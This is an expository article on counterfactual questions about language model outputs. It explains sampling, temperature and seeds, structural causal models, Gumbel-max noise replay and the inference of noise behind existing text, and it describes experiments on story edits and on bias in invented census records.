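# Counterfactual Explanation of Language Model Outputs

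## Language model sampling and counterfactual questions

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one partly at random, and repeats this until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A counterfactual question about such a model starts from an answer it actually gave, the factual output, and asks what it would or might have written had something about that occasion been different. The text that answers this question is the counterfactual output.

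The obvious way to answer a counterfactual question about a language model's output is to make the change and run the model again. Researchers disagree about whether a new run answers the question. Their disagreement is about the role of random sampling, so this section first explains how sampling works.

### From a prompt to a token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

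$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the operator sets.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens. They stand for looking up an order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request, and their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Halving the temperature raises the probability of the order lookup to 0.869. Doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453 and raises the probability of denial to 0.079. Changing the temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their ranking. As the temperature falls towards zero, the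 probability of the top token approaches 1. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually handles that setting by always taking the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

Given the same tokens, weights and numerical conditions, the network computes the same probabilities. Randomness enters with the sampler, which draws one token from them. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reshaping the probabilities from drawing a token, two operations that most accounts treat as one. Temperature reshapes the probabilities, as do top-k and top-p sampling, two common ways of cutting off improbable tokens that the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also covers. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add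 up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Without such cutoffs, Aboulalaâ calculates, a 500-token text is almost certain to contain at least one implausible token if such tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The model then bases everything after that token on the mistake.

Aboulalaâ pictures the draw as a dart thrown at a line of length 1, which is cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token's probability. In code, the dart is a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the sampler adds up the probabilities in some order until the total passes $u$. This is called inverse transform sampling. If four tokens have probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, a $u$ of 0.45 picks the third, whose piece runs from 0.30 to 0.60. The order of the pieces doesn't affect how often each token comes up, but it does matter for counterfactuals.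 Other methods draw with exactly the same probabilities. The Gumbel-max sampler, for example, adds a separate random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum. In any of these methods, the noise is the random numbers that determine the choice once the probabilities are given.

The chosen token is then added to the text, and the network computes probabilities for the next position. Changing one token therefore changes the input to every later step. In Hydari and Iqbal's support agent, it can lead the agent to escalate a case instead of looking up an order. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

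### What a seed holds fixed

Most computers use a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The seed is the number that starts it, and equal seeds give equal streams of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal explain what this means for text. If two copies of a model have the same weights, prompt and sampler, and their generators are in the same state, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. They then begin the next step in the same condition, so they produce the same text to the end. Sampling is therefore repeatable if one controls everything, though it is still random in the sense that matters to a user.

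Customers of a hosted model do not control everything. Outputs are "non-deterministic by default", according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, which offers the seed as a way to get some control. Microsoft's *reproducible output* promises a best effort with the seed and no guarantee. Even that much may be going away: a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes the setting as deprecated in one of the company's interfaces and missing from another. (That is a customer's reading and not an announcement.)

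Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output every time either. Hydari and Iqbal cite an explanation from He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Servers process many customers' prompts together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the results are rounded. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can make the model pick the other token, and the outputs differ from that point on.

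Even if the seed worked perfectly, it would not answer a counterfactual question by itself. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that is asked for its favorite color, replies "My favorite color is blue" and adds a sentence about the sea. The counterfactual question is what it would have added if it had said "purple" instead. We could give the model the prompt followed by "My favorite color is purple" and restart the generator from the old seed. But those five words are now input, so the sampler no longer uses random numbers to generate them. If each word is one token, the next token gets the first random number instead of the sixth, and every later draw is also shifted by five places. To rerun the original generation with one thing changed, each position in the text has to keep the random numbers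 it had in the original run.

### What could have been different

Counterfactual questions are most often about a change to the prompt. Beckers focuses on this case in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, asking what the output might have been if the prompt had been $x^*$, given that the actual prompt was $x$ and the output was $y$.

One can also keep the prompt and change a token the model has already written, as in the example of blue and purple. Chatzi and colleagues do this with a short fantasy story about a Captain Lyra who looks for a golden island. They rename her Maeve in the opening sentence, keep everything before the name fixed, and ask how the story would have continued.

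The change can also be to the model. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) ask how a given sentence would have read if a version of the model with altered parameters had produced it. One of their altered models is GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, edited with other researchers' method to place the Louvre in Rome. Changing a setting such as temperature arguably counts as changing the model too, since Beckers treats a model at two different settings as, in effect, two models.

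A new prompt, a replaced word and an edited weight all affect the sampler by changing the probabilities at later steps. A counterfactual question must also specify how to treat the sampling noise.

People ask counterfactual questions for different reasons. One is to explain a single output by looking for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a clearly different answer, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Chatzi and colleagues looked for bias by having two small open models invent census records, then asking what income each fictional person would have had if the record had listed a different sex. Ravfogel and colleagues checked what a model edit had changed by comparing original sentences with their counterfactuals on subjects the edit should not have affected. Researchers can also compare several models by giving them all the same noise, which according to Beckers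 can reduce the number of samples needed. They can test a model's account of itself by asking what it would have answered to a different prompt and comparing that with the answers it actually gives.

### Pearl's three levels and the structural causal model

This vocabulary comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns patterns in observed data. For example, an operator reading old logs might notice that prompts containing "please" tend to get longer answers. Intervention concerns what happens when one acts. The operator could add "please" to a thousand prompts, sample the answers, and compare their average length with that of answers to the same prompts without it. The counterfactual level concerns a particular past event. The operator could take one past answer to a prompt without "please" and ask how long that answer would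 have been if the prompt had included the word.

Ravfogel and colleagues object that work on language models uses these terms loosely, especially "counterfactual". Intervening on a model produces new answers, but none of them corresponds to a particular original answer. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense describes what a particular original answer would have been under the intervention.

To answer questions at the third level Pearl uses a structural causal model (Ravfogel and colleagues call it a structural equation model). Each variable in it is a function of its direct causes and of a noise term,

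$$V_n = f_n(\mathrm{PA}(V_n), U_n),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}(V_n)$ stands for the causes, or parents, of $V_n$, and $U_n$ is noise with a known probability distribution. No variable may be its own cause, even at several removes. All the chance sits in the noise: once the noise has its values, the equations determine everything else.

Token generation fits this form without much forcing. Chatzi and colleagues write step $i$ as

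$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i .$$

The network $f_D$ turns the text so far, $S_{i-1}$, into a set of token probabilities $D_i$. The sampler $f_T$ turns those probabilities and the noise $U_i$ into a token $T_i$. The token is then added to the end of the text for the next step.

Computing a counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise. From what the model actually wrote, work out which noise values could have produced it, and how probable each of them is.
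2. Make the change, to the prompt, a token or the parameters, and leave the other equations as they are.
3. Recompute the output from the changed model with the inferred noise.

For a prompt $x$ that led to output $y$, with $f$ standing for the whole system, the probability that prompt $x^*$ would have led to $y^*$ is

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = \sum_{u:\ f(u,\,x^*)\,=\,y^*} P(u \mid x, y).$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of the noise values that fit what happened and would have given $y^*$ under the other prompt. If the system recorded its noise during the original run, step 1 only requires looking it up, and the answer is a single text. Without a record, several noise values usually fit, so the answer is a probability distribution over texts. Beckers instead prefers nondeterministic causal models for language models, which treat the draw of a token as fundamentally random rather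 than determined by hidden noise.

### Why probabilities alone do not fix the answer

The formula requires $f$, which includes the sampler, so knowing all of a model's probabilities for every prompt is not enough to determine $f$. Beckers gives a small example that shows how much the probabilities leave undetermined.

A simple "language model" takes a prompt $X$ and gives an answer $Y$, each either 0 or 1. It answers 1 with probability $p$ when the prompt is 1 and $q$ when the prompt is 0, where $p < q$. In this example, $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$. The noise $U$ has four possible values, one for each way the answer can depend on the prompt. The table gives two choices of probabilities for these values. When the prompt and answer are both 1, the answer copies the prompt in the copying model, whereas in the constant model it would have been 1 for either prompt.

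| Noise | Rule for the answer | Answer to prompt 1 | Answer to prompt 0 | Probability in the copying model | Probability in the constant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | same as the prompt | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| U = 1 | opposite of the prompt | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| U = 2 | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| U = 3 | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Prompt 1 leads to answer 1 when the noise is 0 or 3, two rows whose probabilities add up to 0.3 in both models. Prompt 0 leads to answer 1 when the noise is 1 or 3, two rows whose probabilities add up to 0.5 in both models. Sending prompts and counting answers therefore can't distinguish the models.

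Suppose the prompt was 1 and the answer was 1, and we want the probability that prompt 0 would have led to answer 0. In the copying model, the noise must have been 0, since the only other value that fits has probability 0. With that noise, prompt 0 gives answer 0, so the counterfactual probability is 1. In the constant model, the noise must have been 3, so the answer would still have been 1 and the counterfactual probability is 0. Two models with the same observable behavior can therefore imply opposite counterfactual answers, each with complete certainty.

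Beckers's formal definition requires every noise value to have positive probability, which the zeros in the table violate, so he gives each model its own three-valued noise. In general, the copying model gives the rules "same" and "opposite" the probabilities $p$ and $q$. This works only if $p + q$ is at most 1, a condition Beckers does not state. When the sum is larger, the rule "always 1" must have a probability of at least $p + q - 1$, and the chance that the answer would have flipped cannot exceed $(1-q)/p$. His conclusion that the probabilities are "entirely unbounded" is therefore too strong as a general claim. The weaker claim that the observable probabilities are compatible with a range of answers still holds and is enough here.

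More experiments would not settle a counterfactual question, because, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, two structural models can agree on the result of every possible intervention and still disagree on counterfactuals. Besides the probabilities, an answer requires either knowledge of the sampler or an assumption about it. Relying on knowledge has an odd consequence, although it seems the better option. If a company replaced inverse transform sampling with the Gumbel-max sampler, customers could not detect the change from the answers, yet what the model "would have said" to another prompt could be different from then on.

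### Two tokens, A and B

Chatzi and colleagues give an example small enough to try every method on. A model chooses between two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and draws A. Then a change, such as a different word in the prompt, a different earlier token or a different weight in the network, shifts the probabilities to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The counterfactual question is whether the model would still have written A with the new probabilities.

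The change raised A's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, so it is natural to expect that the model would still have drawn A. This holds for a sampler that throws a dart at a line from 0 to 1 on which A's piece comes first. The model drew A, so the dart landed below 0.6. After the change, A's piece extends to 0.7, so the same dart is certain to hit A again. If the model had drawn B, the dart would have landed between 0.6 and 1, and after the change it would hit A in a quarter of those cases.

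But the probabilities don't determine where A's piece lies on the line. Suppose the sampler lists A first before the change, but lists B first afterward, so that B now occupies the line from 0 to 0.3. If the model originally drew A, the dart landed below 0.6 and has an even chance of being in B's new piece, so the model would have kept A with a probability of only 0.5. If it originally drew B, it would always have switched to A. Pieces also move in real systems, though this two-token sampler is contrived. Aboulalaâ notes that implementations usually sort tokens from most to least probable and re-sort them at every step, so a changed prompt can change their order.

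These are the two extremes, and any counterfactual probability for A from 0.5 to 1 is compatible with the numbers. Running the model again amounts to throwing a new dart, which gives 0.7 whichever token the model drew the first time. Both ways of arranging the line also give 0.7 when averaged over many original runs, since $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$ for the fixed order and $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$ for the swapped one.

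## Replaying the sampler's randomness

When someone asks what a text would have been, they mean a particular text that came from a particular run. Chatzi and colleagues therefore take the question to be about the same run with one thing changed. The sampler's noise was part of that run, so it must stay the same.

The paper's favorite-color example shows why the original noise is needed. The model originally follows "blue" with "It is the color of the sea". If we feed it the same conversation through the word "blue" and let it continue with new noise, it generates a thank-you for asking and a question about whether the user likes blue too. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and again use new noise, it generates a thank-you and a question about the user's favorite color. The sea is missing from both continuations, so we can't attribute its absence to "purple". With the original noise, the sentence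 after "purple" is "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the form of the original sentence and changes only the comparison to suit the new color.

The example relies on a simple test. If we change nothing, a method for finding out what would have happened should return what did happen. Replaying the noise passes this test because equal inputs and equal noise give equal tokens, while a fresh run usually fails it. With a fresh run, any difference between the old text and the new one mixes the effect of the change with the effect of new random numbers, and we can't separate the two from a single pair of texts. This is a good argument for replaying the noise when we care about one particular text, although Beckers objects that a model meant to be random has no hidden noise to keep.

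### The Gumbel-max sampler

To replay the noise, one has to know exactly how the sampler turns it into a token. Chatzi and colleagues therefore replace the usual sampler with the Gumbel-max sampler, which picks

$$T_i = \arg\max_{t \in V}\ \{\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\}.$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, $D_{i,t}$ is the probability that the network gives token $t$ at step $i$, and $U_{i,t}$ is a random number from the standard Gumbel distribution, drawn separately for each token at each step. A computer produces each one by drawing $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\log(-\log u)$. About 97% of the results lie between −1.5 and 4.

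This picks each token with the probability the network gives it, which we can see by treating the choice as a race. The quantity $E = -\log u$ is an exponential random waiting time with an average of 1, and the sum $\log D + U$ equals $-\log(E/D)$. The token with the largest sum is therefore the one with the smallest $E/D$, which we can read as its finishing time. Doubling a token's probability halves its finishing time. When waiting times are exponential, each runner's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, which here is the token's probability.

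The two-token example illustrates replay. Tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 before the change, and 0.7 and 0.3 after it. The table shows three possible pairs of noise values.

| Noise for A | Noise for B | Sums before (A, B) | Token before | Sums after (A, B) | Token after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.21, −0.42 | A | −0.06, −0.70 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.31, −0.12 | B | −0.16, −0.40 | A |
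| 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.31, 0.58 | B | −0.16, 0.30 | B |

The change adds 0.15 to A's sum and subtracts 0.29 from B's, whatever the noise. This shifts the gap between them by 0.44 in A's favor, so an observed A always stays A, while an observed B stays B only if its lead was larger than 0.44.

An observed B stays B with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With the new probabilities, the sampler draws B in 30% of all runs. Since runs that originally gave A never switch, these must all come from the 40% of runs that originally gave B.

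### Replay step by step

The procedure of Chatzi and colleagues needs no retraining and no special prompt:

1. During the original run, save the state of the random number generator at every step, along with the text.
2. Choose the position to change and the token to put there.
3. Copy the original tokens before that position, and insert the new token.
4. At each later position, restore the generator to the state it had at that position in the original run, and let it produce the same Gumbel numbers again. Run the network on the changed text, add the logarithms of the new probabilities to the old noise, and append the token with the largest sum.
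5. Stop when the sampler picks the end-of-text token or the text reaches its maximum length.

Restoring the state at every position avoids the shift in random numbers that comes from reusing a seed.

Saving the generator's state at each step is enough to recreate all the noise values of that step, because the generator is deterministic. In PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, a state consists of 16 integers according to Chatzi and colleagues, so an answer of 500 tokens requires 8,000 integers. Saving the noise itself would require 25 million values for the same answer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The network still has to process the changed text, which takes about as much computation as generating any text of the same length.

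### Counterfactual stability

Many other samplers would also allow replay, but Chatzi and colleagues chose this one for a property that comes from medicine. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, wanted to check treatment policies that a computer had learned from patient records by asking whether the learned policy would have saved individual patients who had died. In a simulation of sepsis with 1,000 patients, their model predicted this for about 10%. In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, because the model had no information about glucose. Estimates of average benefit had made the same bad policy look better than the physicians'.

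Such answers depend on the assumed sampler, and some samplers give strange ones. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which a patient has four possible outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and a different treatment would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The observed outcome is the second. With inverse transform sampling, this means the dart landed between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the new treatment, that interval belongs to the third outcome, so the patient would have had the third outcome instead, even though the new treatment makes it less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. If the sampler lists the fourth outcome before the third, the same dart gives the fourth.

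Counterfactual stability rules out the switch to the third outcome. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ before the change and $p'_i$ its probability afterward, and suppose that $i$ is what happened. A sampler is counterfactually stable if, for every other outcome $j$,

$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{counterfactual outcome is } j \mid \text{observed } i) = 0.$$

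The outcome can switch from $i$ to $j$ only if the probability of $j$ was multiplied by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. If no $j$ meets this condition, the outcome is certain to stay $i$.

The Gumbel-max sampler has this property because the noise stays the same when the probabilities change from $p$ to $p'$. The change adds $\log(p'_j/p_j)$ to the sum for each outcome $j$, so another outcome can replace the winner only if this term is larger for it than for the winner.

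A formula from de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, makes the probabilities easy to calculate. If two runs have probabilities $p$ and $q$ and share their Gumbel noise, the chance that both pick outcome $k$ is

$$\frac{p_k q_k}{p_k q_k + \sum_{i \ne k} \max(p_i q_k,\ q_i p_k)}.$$

For tokens A and B, this gives a probability of 0.6 that both runs produce A and 0.3 that both produce B. Dividing by the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 1 and 0.75, as before. The two runs agree 90% of the time, compared with 54% for independent runs. For the patient, the formula gives a probability of about 0.77 that the second outcome would have happened anyway. The remaining 0.23 goes to the fourth outcome, the only one whose probability rose.

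With only two outcomes, stability determines the counterfactual answer, and throwing a dart at a line with the outcomes in a fixed order gives the same values, 1 and 0.75. Different samplers can give different answers when there are three or more outcomes, and a language model has tens of thousands at every step.

Under this property, a token can still change when its own probability rises, if another token's probability rises by a larger factor. Suppose three tokens go from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the model drew the first. The first token's probability rose by a factor of 1.2 and the third's by 1.5, so a switch to the third is possible. By the same formula, it happens about 5% of the time. In general, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, replay makes the observed token more probable than it would be otherwise.

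Stability also isn't unique to the Gumbel-max sampler. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) prefer to choose a sampler that gives low-variance estimates.

### From Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two open models with about eight billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. The Llama model generated the story of Captain Lyra at a temperature of 0.9. The prompt asked for a fantasy story about a captain, with either a happy or a sad ending. In Lyra's sad ending, she finds the golden island and reaches for its treasure, but the island fades and she realizes what she has sacrificed for riches.

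When the captain is renamed Maeve and the sampler uses new noise, the story departs from the original within a few words. Maeve meets a goddess who vanishes and leaves a carved box. With the original noise, the second sentence and the start of the third are identical to the original. The two versions diverge where the original has "Lyra" and the new one has "she". Maeve then wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, and the story ends with a kiss.

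Changing the name altered the plot, which one might not have expected. Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the model's probabilities are sensitive even to minor changes, and they found the same with other edits. Renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeats Lyra. Replacing "sea" with "blue" in the first sentence brought back a dead lover. Deleting the adjective "trusty" changed only the last few words, where a captain "haunted by the what-ifs" became one lost at sea.

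These stories also show how little control replay gives over a long text. Stability applies to one draw at a time, and once one token differs, small differences in the later probabilities can add up to a new plot. The stories also come from only one set of noise values. Another set might have given Maeve the sad ending and Lyra the happy one, so the stories don't show that the model prefers happy endings for captains called Maeve.

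### Edit distance on 2,000 prompts

For a systematic test, Chatzi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from LMSYS Chat 1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had both models answer briefly. They then made two altered versions of each answer, one with a random token replaced in the first half and one with a random token replaced in the second half. They chose each replacement by setting the original token's probability to zero and sampling from the remaining plausible tokens. For each of the 4,000 altered answers, they regenerated the text after the replaced token once with the original noise and once with new noise.

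Chatzi and colleagues compared each regenerated ending with the original by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, adjusted for length. The endings generated with the original noise were closer on average, for both models and across the temperatures tested. They plot the averages but do not list the values. Llama's endings were closer to the originals than Ministral's with either method.

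The direction of this result is expected, since shared noise favors the original token at every step where the preceding text is still similar. The more useful finding is that the advantage persists over whole answers, even though a forced change of token can change much of the text that follows. Edit distance does not measure whether the counterfactual is correct, but that measurement is unnecessary here. The Gumbel-max sampler produced the original answers, so replaying its noise gives the correct counterfactual by construction, provided one accepts that the question is about the same run.

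To measure how much of the similarity depends on stability, Chatzi and colleagues repeated the test on the Llama model with inverse transform sampling and a fixed order of tokens. Replaying this sampler's random numbers also produced endings closer to the original than new random numbers did, but not as close as with the Gumbel-max sampler.

So some of the benefit comes from reusing noise, and stability adds to it. The likely reason is that each token keeps its own noise value in the Gumbel-max sampler. On the line from 0 to 1, a token's piece moves whenever the probability of any token listed before it changes, so the same random draw can land in a different piece for reasons unrelated to the token it first hit.

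### Sex, race and income in invented census records

The census test is the closest this work comes to a practical use. Chatzi and colleagues asked each model three times for census data on 50 fictional people. Instead of the 150 people requested in total, Llama produced 127, of whom 114 remained after the researchers removed those with zero income, and Ministral produced 158. Each record listed age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order.

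The order matters because a token can only influence what comes after it. Changing a person's sex can affect income in two ways. The model may give a woman a lower income than a man with the same job, or it may give her a different job, which leads to a different income. To measure the total effect, Chatzi and colleagues changed the sex and replayed everything after it, so that marital status, children and occupation could also change. To measure the direct effect, they changed the sex, kept the other attributes before income fixed, and replayed from income onward.

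In the Llama records, most men would have had the same income or a lower one if they had been women, and most women the same income or a higher one if they had been men. This was true of both effects, and the total effect varied more from person to person. Chatzi and colleagues call both effects moderate. The median incomes of the men and women in the original records were equal, so comparing only the medians would not have revealed either effect.

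That last point is a strong reason to change the sex in the records, but a weaker reason to keep the noise. Changing the sex and drawing the income afresh many times would give the same average effect, just as tokens A and B average to the same probabilities with either method. Keeping the noise adds a before and after for each fictional person, and it usually takes fewer runs to detect a difference because less of the variation is random. Chatzi and colleagues report no comparison with fresh runs for the census records, so it is unknown how many fewer runs are needed there.

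They also changed the race in the records and replayed the rest. Education was scored from 1 (high school) to 5 (doctorate or professional degree). The Ministral model would have given more education to people it had listed as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, if they had belonged to any other group. It would have given less to those it had listed as Asian American. If the people listed as Asian American had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and technology toward the humanities. The Llama results were similar in kind.

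These findings cover only what two models write when asked for census data in one particular format, and are not evidence about actual incomes. Even for conclusions about the models, a few hundred invented people from six generations are a small sample.

### Where the guarantee fails

Most deployed systems cut off improbable tokens with top-k or top-p sampling. The Gumbel-max sampler can do this too, by taking the largest sum among the tokens that remain, but stability is then no longer guaranteed. Suppose the sampler keeps only the top two of three tokens, and the three probabilities change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25. In the original run, it dropped the third token and drew the first. After the change, it drops the second token and keeps the third, which could then be drawn even though the first token's probability grew by a larger factor.

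The first token's probability rose by a factor of 1.4 and the third's by 1.25, so a stable sampler would have to keep the first. But the third token was not in the original draw, so the first token's win is no evidence against the third having a very high noise value. With the top-two cutoff, the third token now has an 18% chance of winning.

The damage seems limited. Chatzi and colleagues repeated the edit-distance test with a range of cutoffs at a temperature of 0.6, and reusing the original noise still gave endings closer to the original than new noise did.

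A more serious obstacle is that someone must install the Gumbel-max sampler before the original run and save the random number generator's states during it. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and a company could do it for its own models with few extra resources. Customers of a hosted model can't, and Beckers notes that this excludes the most popular commercial systems. For text that already exists without such a record, Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that could have produced it.

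Another weakness is that each set of noise values is tied to a position in the text. If the new version says the same thing with one extra word, the sampler chooses every later token using noise that originally belonged to its neighbor, and most of the benefit of sharing noise is lost. de Mijolla and colleagues noticed this while trying to make chatbots answer rephrased questions consistently. Their sampler carries the noise from step to step, drawing a new value only for the token just chosen and rescaling the values of all the others. They prove that this leaves the model's ordinary probabilities unchanged. However, their sampler differs from that of Chatzi and colleagues and could give different answers to counterfactual questions.

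### Tests by other researchers

Experiments by de Mijolla and colleagues also provide independent evidence that shared noise makes texts more alike. They took 300 questions, had another model rephrase them, and generated answers to both versions with four models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Sharing noise between the two answers made them more similar in meaning at every temperature above zero. Getting the same consistency by lowering the temperature alone would require roughly halving it. The largest gains, over 10% in some cases, came from combining shared noise with averaging the model's probabilities over several paraphrases, so the noise accounts for only part of those gains.

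All these models are old now. Chatzi and colleagues published the final version of their paper in May 2025, still using Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They leave open whether larger models would be more or less sensitive to a changed word.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Gumbel Machine* on somewhat later models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B. They wanted to show students an improved version of their own writing that stays close to the original. Since students had written the originals, there was no noise to record, so McNichols and colleagues inferred noise values under which the model would have written the same text. They then replayed these values with a prompt that asked for a different score.

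On school students' summaries, replay alone raised similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56 with the Llama model, on a scale where 1 means identical. On essays by university students learning English, it raised similarity from 0.31 to 0.40. The rewrites matched the requested score slightly less well than they did without replay. After McNichols and colleagues also trained the model to follow the scoring rules, replay still increased similarity, from 0.32 to 0.39 for the summaries and from 0.22 to 0.48 for the essays. For the essays, however, agreement with the requested score fell from 0.61 to 0.40.

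Some of this gain may come from a very low sampling temperature rather than from the replayed noise, unless the comparison runs used an equally low one. McNichols and colleagues multiply the Gumbel noise by a factor $\beta$, which they set to 0.1 for the summaries and 0.05 for the essays. This has the same effect on the choice of token as setting the temperature to $\beta$.

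## Recovering the randomness behind text that already exists

Replaying the noise requires a record of it, which almost no text has. Ravfogel and colleagues ask how a sentence would have read if an altered model had written it, starting from the text alone.

The solution is to work backward from the sentence to the noise. The sentence rules out most values of the noise, because they would have produced a different sentence. Hindsight Gumbel sampling draws one of the remaining values at random, in proportion to its probability, and the altered model is then run with that value. The sampling carries out the first of Pearl's three steps, inferring the noise, for the Gumbel-max sampler, which picks the token with the largest sum of log-probability and noise.

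### From the winning token to the noise

Suppose a model is continuing "The Louvre is in" and has a vocabulary of only three tokens. It gives Paris a probability of 0.6, London 0.3 and Rome 0.1, and it writes "Paris". An edit to the model then changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Nobody recorded the noise, so all we know is that the sum for Paris was the largest. The algorithm has four steps:

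1. Draw a value for the winning sum, the one for Paris, from the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Draw the sums for London and Rome from Gumbel distributions that are shifted by their own log-probabilities and end at the winning sum, so that neither can exceed it.
3. Subtract each token's log-probability from its sum. What remains is the noise.
4. Add this noise to the edited model's log-probabilities and take the largest sum.

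It may seem odd that step 1 ignores how probable the winner was. The picture of a race, in which each token's speed is its probability, explains why. The winning time depends only on the total speed of all the runners, and that total is 1 whoever wins. Exponential waiting times also have no memory, so when the winner finishes, each loser still has a fresh exponential wait ahead of it. If $t$ is the winning time and $E_i$ is a new exponential random number with an average of 1, loser $i$ finishes at $t + E_i/p_i$, and its sum is

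$$-\log\left(t + \frac{E_i}{p_i}\right).$$

The table shows three runs of the algorithm for the same observed "Paris". Each cell lists the values for Paris, London and Rome in that order.

| Run | Inferred sums | Noise after subtraction | Sums in the edited model | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, −1.34, −1.70 | 1.20, −0.14, 0.60 | −0.41, −2.44, 0.24 | Rome |
| 2 | 1.20, −0.83, −2.51 | 1.71, 0.37, −0.21 | 0.11, −1.93, −0.56 | Paris |
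| 3 | −0.18, −0.62, −2.32 | 0.33, 0.58, −0.02 | −1.28, −1.72, −0.38 | Rome |

Over many runs, two thirds give Rome and one third give Paris. London never appears because its probability fell by the same factor as Paris's and the sampler is counterfactually stable.

So the answer to the counterfactual question is a distribution, even for one token. To estimate how likely a particular sentence would have been to mention Rome, one has to run the algorithm many times and count how often Rome appears. Ravfogel and colleagues generate one counterfactual for each original in their experiments, so each pair of sentences they print shows one of many possible counterfactuals.

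For a longer text, one applies steps 1 to 3 at every position, using the original model's probabilities given the text up to that point. If the original system excluded improbable tokens, that exclusion counts as part of the model's computation. The altered model then generates its own version from the beginning, using the inferred noise. If that version is longer than the original, one draws new noise for the extra positions, since the original text contains no information about them. Texts have no fixed maximum length, so Ravfogel and colleagues extend Pearl's framework to infinitely many variables, whereas Chatzi and colleagues work with texts of limited length.

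If the model is left unchanged, the method returns the original sentence, as it should, because every noise value that fits the sentence produces it again.

The pseudocode in one version of the paper gets step 1 wrong. It draws the winner's noise from the standard Gumbel distribution, whereas the proof draws the winning sum, as above. The two differ because a token that won probably had more noise than average, especially if its probability was low. In the Louvre example, the pseudocode would keep Paris 23% of the time rather than 33%. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they overstate how much the altered models changed.

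### The argument from Thurstone's model of choice

The inferred noise is valid only if a Gumbel-max sampler produced the text, which we can't confirm from the text alone. Ravfogel and colleagues defend this assumption with a model from psychology.

In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that a person choosing among several options gives each one a fixed strength plus a random fluctuation, and picks the option with the largest total. The fluctuations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which Thurstone took to be normal. In a language model, the network's scores can serve as the strengths. The remaining question is which distribution of fluctuations would turn these scores into the softmax probabilities.

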